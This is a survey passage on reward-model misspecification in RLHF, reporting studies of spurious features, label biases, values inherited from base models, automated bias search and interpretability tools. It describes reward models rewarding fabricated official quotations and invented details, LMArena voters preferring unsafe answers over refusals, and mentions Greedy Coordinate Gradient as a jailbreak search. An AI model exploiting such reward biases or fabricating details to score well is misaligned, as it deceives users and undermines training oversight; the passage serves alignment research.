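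A small calculation shows how complete the ambiguity is. Let $s$ be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, let $c$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let the reward be

$$r = w_s s + w_c c.$$

The large red box scores $w_s + w_c$ and the small blue box scores 0. Any two weights that add up to 3 give a gap of 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the large red box 95% of the time. But if the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the gap is $w_s - w_c$, so different pairs of weights that add up to 3 give different predictions.

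| Weight on size | Weight on colour | Chance of choosing large red over small blue | Chance of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

More of the original pairs can't help to choose between these rows, because each one adds a term to the loss that depends only on $w_s + w_c$. A million of them would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about how it splits between $w_s$ and $w_c$. Even one label on the new pair is evidence about the split. If enough people compare the new pair to show that they choose the large blue box 95% of the time, then $w_s - w_c = 3$. The original pairs give $w_s + w_c = 3$, so $w_s = 3$ and $w_c = 0$.

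Training still ends at a particular split, which tends to favour the feature with the stronger signal. In this linear model, each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. Starting from zero, the two weights above would both end at 1.5. Suppose instead that red has the value 2, perhaps because colour is more conspicuous in the image than size. Training then ends with weights of 0.6 on size and 1.2 on colour. Colour adds 2.4 to the score of a red box and size adds 0.6 to the score of a large one, so the model predicts that people will choose the small red box over the large blue one 86% of the time. Real networks aren't linear, but something similar may have happened in Seaquest, where the score display changed on the same step as the reward.

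Hwang and colleagues tested the problem on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. A reward model for picking up the cube, trained on camera images, ranked 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly with the usual colours but 16.7% after the colours were swapped. For pulling the cube, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%, so both models had evidently learned to rely on colour.

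When the reward models received each cube's size and colour as numbers instead of images, their accuracy with swapped colours was 54.0% for picking and 98.7% for pushing, even though colour predicted the labels perfectly in both tasks.

The researchers also varied the amount of data for a model trained on picking and placing together. Going from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task raised its accuracy with swapped colours from 57.3% to 69.3% on picking. On placing, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.0% at 1,000 pairs, then fell to 76.7% at 2,000. By the calculation above, accuracy should not have improved. It may have improved because the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so the combined data contained some evidence against colour.

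Language reward models have the same freedom. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. The largest models for judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

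Some disagreement is unavoidable when several summaries are about equally good. But models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, even though all 25 models were fine-tuned on the same preference data. The starting network therefore influences which of the many possible rules a model learns during fine-tuning.

### What people's labels favour

Labels can also teach the wrong rule directly. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the preferences in seven datasets without deciding in advance which ones to test. They converted both responses in each pair into lists of numbers, took the difference, and trained a small network to represent it using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of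 being preferred, after controlling for length. They left out maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers.

The table gives some of the results. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
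|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
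| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The most worrying result is that LMArena voters tend to prefer responses that don't refuse. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The other response was often unsafe, and people overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. A dislike of refusals could be reasonable in other cases, since many refusals are unhelpful.

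The datasets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, and the result may be a compromise that no group of annotators would endorse. People disagree within datasets too. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each response one score for everybody will mostly learn the majority's taste.

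These are correlations, so a feature may predict people's choices without being the reason for them. The features also achieve only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, so the reward model uses information that the descriptions miss.

The person who judges a response often wrote the prompt too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers because of their profession. Jargon is therefore correlated with approval in the data, and a reward model trained without information about who is asking could learn to reward jargon for everyone.

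Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the context. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out in the average.

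Bad labels on one subject can affect a reward model's scores on others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs, about either medicine or finance, whose labels favoured harmful answers. The models then also preferred harmful answers to open-ended general questions. A control model trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one didn't develop a general preference for harm. Language models fine-tuned on the same harmful pairs were affected far less than the reward models.

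### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a base model's leanings survive its conversion into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up on an odd result from the group's earlier work. They had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Two reward models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

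The new study covered ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. To measure the models' values, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success", "skills" and "capability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the median rank that each reward model gave to the words on each list.

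When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal shows that the models weren't simply giving higher scores to certain words whatever the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups therefore overlap a lot, but the difference extends to the highest-scoring words, which matter most when a policy trains on the reward. Among each model's top ten tokens, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and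 2.33 agency words. Since the Llama models also had more communion words than agency words, their preference for agency is only relative to Gemma.

A second set of lists covered five moral themes. On questions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This evidence is weaker, because only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models may have favoured the words regardless of the question.

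Comparing existing reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the reward models also differ in other ways, such as size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the base models directly, using Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama with 3 billion. They calculated the log probability that each model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the instruction-trained and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before any training with rewards.

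The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. If $\beta$ is the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_1$, the best policy $\pi_2$ for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

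$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither was derived from the other. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw formula has a practical problem with words that neither model would ever use. If the probability of a nonsense token is $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-6}$ in the other, the log ratio is 13.8. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 gets only 1.39, although this difference is the one a user would notice. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

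$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The common word now scores 0.35 and the nonsense token about 0.000007. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the measure recovered all ten words.

In a comparison of the small Gemma and Llama models on the original question, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 tokens the models share. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though all 21 comparisons used the same question.

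The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using identical settings for both base models, Gemma and Llama. They trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. In the Skywork runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. Across the finished models, the choice of dataset made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 preferences largely removed it.

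Other base models may need more data. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest amount of data. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. However, their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its leanings.

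Preferring freedom to love is unexpected because nobody chose it and the developers' preference data didn't require it, but it isn't a mistake in the way that rewarding a score display is. The data probably contain few pairs that compare the two values, so the base model's preference can persist without causing the reward model to misrank many training pairs. One-word answers are far from normal chatbot use. The group earlier found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but it is still unclear how much these preferences affect the score of a full-length response.

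### Habits in the sampled responses

The responses in a preference dataset usually come from language models, often the one that developers are about to train. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that if the better responses also tend to share some quirk, the reward model can learn to reward the quirk, even when the people or models choosing between the responses do not favour it.

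Sampling also determines which preferences a reward model can learn from a dataset. If two responses never differ in some respect, the labels can't show which version people prefer, and the reward model's behaviour in that respect will depend on its starting point. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. PRISM therefore provides more information about how people want a chatbot to discuss a topic such as abortion than about which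 considerations they want it to raise.

### What better labels would fix

More accurate labels are the right fix when people chose something the designer does not want. Movva and colleagues showed this by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena labels, starting with the pairs where a refusal lost most clearly to an unsafe response. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the safe response in 46.2%, and its performance in other areas did not measurably change. The labels had caused much of the problem, although 46.2% is still a poor result.

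Labelling more accurately does not help when the labels are already right, as with the red and blue boxes. The preference against sustainability in Community Alignment is probably a naturally occurring example. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Correcting this would require pairs in which the answer that discusses sustainability is better.

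A label can also include more information than the choice alone. Hwang and colleagues added a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the reward model to explain the preference using only the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. With 1,000 pairs per task, this raised accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours from 60.0% to 82.0%. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy was 78.3%. However, the reasons were computer-generated and always correct. People are often wrong about why they prefer something, and a false reason would point the model towards the wrong feature.

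For inherited values, the choice of base model and the subjects the pairs cover probably matter more than the accuracy of each label. Christian and colleagues did not test this directly, because they varied the source and amount of preference data but not its accuracy. Quirks in the sampled responses require different data, such as pairs of equally good responses in which only one has the quirk, and developers can only construct these pairs once they know what the quirk is.

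## How are such computations found when nobody knows what to look for?

A developer who suspects that a reward model responds to a particular feature can easily test this by writing pairs of responses that differ only in that feature and comparing their scores. But few developers would think to test whether the model favours triple spaces between words, so they also need a way to find features to test.

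One place to look is the preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their cue-finding program on RewardBench 2 without telling it what to look for, and it recovered several familiar cues. On the safety questions, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. The odds of a particular label were 161 times higher for responses containing such a refusal than for responses without one. On the factual questions the labels depended on headings, and on the maths questions they depended on a didactic opening. This kind of search finds what a reward model could learn from similar data. To find what a particular model has learned, researchers have to search through its scores or examine its internals.

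### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so researchers can score every one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models from five developers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Nine were among the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Their vocabularies, about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and about 128,000 for the Llama models, include word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

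This search revealed the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever, which Christian and colleagues later traced to the base models. It also found answers that nobody would have thought to test. The smallest Gemma model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The model also scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun is a grammatical answer.

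The lowest scores differed even more. The same Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, along with "pathologist". A Llama model from the same developer gave them mostly to fragments of code. The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers affected the Gemma model more, and training for helpful answers affected the Llama model more.

Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists", and the Gemma model scored "blacks" about the same as "killers". Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data. If so, the presence of these words is another spurious feature. The study didn't test this explanation, because developers rarely document their training data well enough.

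The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. They collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users and had each reward model score more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the users but had an average rank of 6,591 across the models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for the users and 5,913th for the models. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). Some disagreement is therefore expected, but a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain this way.

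The models' rankings also differed from each other. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between models, so two models typically ordered about 78% of the pairs the same way. Between models and people it averaged 0.29, or about 65% of the pairs. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Substituting one high-scoring reward model for another is therefore risky, at least on questions of value.

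### Framing, common words and longer answers

Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few scored high on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", so the second ranking was not simply the first in reverse. When the question asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually.

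The researchers compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to good points when choosing an option and to bad points when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators only which response is better may make reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on judgments of which response is worse.

Common words also tended to score higher. This could be partly because positive words are common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Frequency still predicted higher scores in two models when the question asked for the best thing, in five when it asked for the greatest and in eight when it asked for the worst. The researchers suspect that the base model's tendency to assign common words higher probability carries over into the reward. Alternatively, obscure words may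 usually be worse answers to a simple question.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. The researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method others had developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from any string, uses the gradient of the score to choose promising token swaps, and repeats. It isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring answer, and it needs access to the model's weights.

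On the small Gemma model, the search for high-scoring answers found "LOVE" between two markers for bold text. It scored 9.0, nearly double the 4.6 for the word alone. This fits the preference for bold text that other researchers found in ordinary chat. The search for low-scoring answers returned strings containing "Jews" as answers about both the greatest and the worst thing ever, so the score did not depend only on how positive the word was. Many of the longer results are ungrammatical. One high-scoring answer about the worst thing ever begins with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!"

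### Letting a language model propose the biases

Developers care most about full-length responses, but there are too many possible responses to search them all. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search through descriptions of features instead. A language model proposes a feature, such as "ends with a question", and the researchers measure whether the reward model gives higher scores to responses that have it.

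Let $A$ be the feature, $x$ a user's prompt, and $y^i_{A=1}$ and $y^i_{A=0}$ two versions of a response, one with the feature and one without. The reward model's bias strength is the average difference in score:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[R(x, y^i_{A=1}) - R(x, y^i_{A=0})\right].$$

A judge, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the two versions. Its bias strength is

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[J(x, y^i_{A=1}, y^i_{A=0})\right],$$

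where $J$ inside the brackets is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the feature, 0 if it prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie. The feature counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. Suppose the reward differences for four pairs are 2, 1, −1 and 2, and the judge prefers the version without the feature in three pairs and calls the fourth a tie. Then $R(A) = 1$ and $J(A) = 0.125$, so the feature is a bias. With this definition, the search can only find preferences that the judge doesn't share.

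The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts for each. Preferences can depend on the topic. The reward model they studied, Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The search then runs as follows for each topic:

1. Six language models, most of them small, write responses to the prompts, and the reward model scores them.
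2. Another language model reads groups of responses with their scores and proposes features that could explain the differences. Similar proposals are merged, leaving 64.
3. A language model rewrites responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The search discards weak candidates and keeps about 16 that do well on both measures, meaning that few others have both a higher $R(A)$ and a lower $J(A)$.
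5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to the third step, for five rounds of testing in total.

In the second step, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the responses with the highest rewards appeared to have the lowest. This prompted the language model to look for bad features in the responses that the reward model scored highest. The researchers also didn't tell the language model that they were looking for reward-model biases, since it might then have listed ones described in its training data.

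Testing hundreds of features will produce some apparent biases by chance. The researchers therefore retested the shortlisted features on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the feature has no effect. After removing duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, they had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

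The final test used another set of unseen prompts and required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters. To pass, a candidate's second-smallest p-value had to be below 0.01 after being doubled and then multiplied by 17, the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3 give $2 \times 0.0002 \times 17 = 0.0068$, which passes. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

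### Triple spaces and invented details

The preference for triple spaces came from the topic of political opinions. The table traces its ancestry.

| Round | Feature | Reward model's bias, $R(A)$ | Judge's bias, $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
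| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The search that uncovered the reward model's preference for triple spaces began with a single typing error in one of the sampled responses. The first two features it found, spelling mistakes and doubled words, were not biases, because the reward model correctly penalised them. They survived because the judge rated them very poorly and the search discards at most the worst 40% by reward in each round. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so a search limited to features in the samples could not have found this preference. The average reward gap of 0.41 is modest, corresponding to a 60% chance of preference under the Bradley–Terry model. The effect appeared for more than half, but not all, of the conversational topics that called for plain text. Wang and colleagues do not know why the model has this preference.

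The search also found that the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from an official when users asked about plausible events that never happened. In one pair, a user asked whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had secretly let players on different devices play together. In the original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify this. The rewritten answer added a fictitious denial from the game's developer.

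The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own description that asked for specific invented details that weren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. This fault is much more serious than the one with triple spaces. It also shows that the search may find only a narrow example of a wider preference, so people still need to read the pairs.

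The rewrites can also differ from the originals in more than the feature being tested. In several published examples for other features, the original is a one-line refusal and the rewrite adds a sentence, so the reward model may partly be rewarding a longer or more forthcoming answer. For the test of invented details, the researchers told the rewriter to keep the answer's length and not change whether it refused, which reduces this concern but may not remove it.

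### What the automated search would miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to estimate how many the search misses. They made two altered copies of an ordinary reward model's scores. Whenever a response had a chosen feature, they added a fixed amount to its score in one copy and subtracted the same amount in the other, which acted as the judge. They also added random noise to both. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

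The language model usually proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the added reward. Its success depended more on how common the feature was, and it succeeded most often when the sampled responses included a fair share both with and without the feature.

This is encouraging for common features, but less so for strange ones. A language model would probably suggest openings, headings and lists for any set of chatbot responses, whatever the scores. The researchers read the success under heavy noise as a sign that the language model doesn't only propose features that separate high scores from low ones. The test also covered only the first set of proposals and ran ten times per setting. Finding triple spaces took several rounds of variation and a lucky typing error, and there is no estimate of how many similar oddities remain.

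The evidence that variation helps is also weak. Five rounds of testing did better than three, and three did better than one, with 320 features tested per topic in each case. But the judge was expensive, so the researchers ran each version only once and searched only the Skywork family of reward models.

### Explaining one comparison at a time

Another approach is to take two responses and examine why the reward model scored one higher. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) rewrites the responses along a set of attributes chosen in advance. Comparing the rewrites that reverse the model's preference with those that don't suggests which attributes mattered. However, it's possible that none of the rewrites will reverse a given preference, and the explanation can't include attributes missing from the list.

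*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a language model trained to write the explanations. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, the model proposes behaviours that might explain the gap, such as restating the user's situation. Each proposal is then tested by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Further training teaches the model to prefer proposals that pass both tests.

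The researchers tried this on three reward models, with 300 new response pairs each. After training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the method with predefined attributes. If each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass both. Training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. Some of these failures may be due to errors by the rewriter.

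The explanations were much better at predicting which response the reward model preferred, with an accuracy of 82% to 92%. The gap between the two results is a warning that an explanation can correctly predict the preference from a real difference between the responses, even if that difference isn't what affected the score.

From 50 response pairs, He and colleagues identified six possible biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B:

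- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished language
- restating the user's details
- mentioning neighbouring topics
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last is the least familiar. The paper's example adds a claim of "80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports, to a plain estimate that a model will reach about 70% accuracy. The others resemble biases that researchers already knew about. This may be because they are common, but the explainer's training data also included two collections built around known faults, one of them the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the search was not free of preconceptions.

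For an agent that acts in an environment, the equivalent of rewriting a response is changing the agent's actions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* gives the example of a car that gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and would have got 2 for swerving. The paper's method automatically generates such alternatives, searching for ones that stay close to the original behaviour but change the reward a lot. The paper tests it on a reward function learned from demonstrations in a gridworld, where an agent rescues people from a burning building.

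The explanations, which were pairs of trajectories, were tested on a neural network instead of on people. After the network trained on 800 pairs, its predictions for new trajectories had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they accounted for at most about 36% of its variation. The pairs conveyed something about the reward but left out a lot. The network also received 46 hand-made features, such as the average distance from an object, so someone had already decided what might matter.

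### Splitting a score into contributions

All the methods so far treat the reward model as a box that turns text into a number. With access to the weights, researchers can also follow the calculation inside. In the usual design, each layer of the network adds a list of numbers, or vector, to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the reward head multiplies the final vector $h$ by a fixed vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

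$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

Since $h$ is a sum, so is the score. If $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the vectors that the components add, then

$$r = w \cdot h_0 + w \cdot c_1 + \dots + w \cdot c_n + b.$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the reward head.) This calculation is simpler for a reward model than for an ordinary language model, which has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary. Nadaf (2026) built a set of tools around it in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models.

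However, a component can strongly affect the score without contributing to it directly. Suppose $w = (1, 2)$ and an early component adds $(2, -1)$. Its direct contribution is $2 - 2 = 0$, but its output causes a later component to add $(0, 3)$, which contributes 6. Removing the early component also removes the later addition, so the score falls by 6.

Activation patching measures how much a component of a reward model affects the score, including through its influence on later components. Researchers run the model on a preferred response and a rejected one, and record every component's output. They then rerun it on the preferred response, replacing one component's output with the one recorded for the rejected response, and measure how much the score changes.

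### Contributions that do not predict effects

Nadaf compared the two measures on an older Skywork reward model and on ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Nadaf took one preference pair from each of three categories and, for each pair, ranked these 64 components by the size of their contribution and again by the effect of patching them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

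| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In both models, the size of a component's contribution did not predict how much patching it would change the score. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but patching it changed the score very little. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31, although its contribution was unremarkable.

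This is one author's study of two models, and each mean covers only three preference pairs. The interpretation is also open to question. Nadaf attributes the result to redundant paths in the network, which let other components make up for a missing late one, but no component comes after the last MLP to do this. A simpler possibility is that the last MLP adds about the same amount to both responses' scores. It would then raise the scores without affecting which response wins, and swapping its output would change nothing.

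The large effects in early layers need similar caution. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness category was 6.4, so an effect of 30 is too large to reflect only the difference between a good response and a bad one. Replacing the first layer's output with the output for a different text probably disrupts the computation in all later layers. That would show that the model's score depends on the response's text, not that its preferences form in the first layer.

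Patching can also change a network's answer in the way researchers would predict without revealing how the network normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the patch combined two directions in the network's activity. One varied with the concept of interest but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching linked them, so information about the concept reached the output by a route the network hadn't been using.

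Like saliency maps, contributions are still useful as a quick source of hypotheses. On Nadaf's hardware, calculating them took about 10 seconds per preference pair, while patching all 64 components took about half an hour.

### Sparse autoencoders

Layers are also hard to interpret. A developer who knows that the 30th MLP raised the score still doesn't know whether it did so because of politeness or bullet points. Individual numbers in the residual stream are no easier to interpret, since each one usually helps represent many concepts.

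A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the first one's activity in a more readable form. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$ and represents each activity vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises active features or allows only a fixed number of them at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most and name the feature.

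For a reward model, multiplying by $w$ splits the score among the features, each contributing $f_i (w \cdot d_i)$. If a feature's activity $f_i$ is 3 and $w \cdot d_i$ is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the score. Ranking the features by $w \cdot d_i$ should produce a list of what the model rewards, without anyone guessing in advance. But each term is only a direct contribution, so it has the same weakness as the contributions of layers. Nadaf's library includes the calculation, but the paper leaves the experiment for later.

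Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used a different ranking. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are a feature's total activity on the chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, the feature's score is

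$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

A feature with totals of 80 and 20 gets 0.4 if $C$ is 50. The constant prevents rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the highest rating.

Shi and colleagues tested these features by using them to find the preference pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversing the labels of a small share of those pairs, and training new reward models. The new models did much worse on safety and about as well on general chat, so the features did track safety. But the relevance ratings were designed to discard features that separated chosen from rejected responses for reasons unrelated to safety, and those are the features that someone looking for unexpected computations would want. *SteerRM* (2026) also starts from a known concept, since it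 finds formatting features by comparing responses that differ in format.

The first attempt to use sparse autoencoders without a target concept came in 2024, when two researchers trained them on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the old language model GPT-J. They looked for features whose removal changed the score most, then wrote prompts to check what each one did. The model gave lower scores to answers containing web addresses or "I don't know", and higher scores to answers that added "Thank you. No problem!" or conceded that the user was right. Removing the relevant features usually eliminated only part of these score differences.

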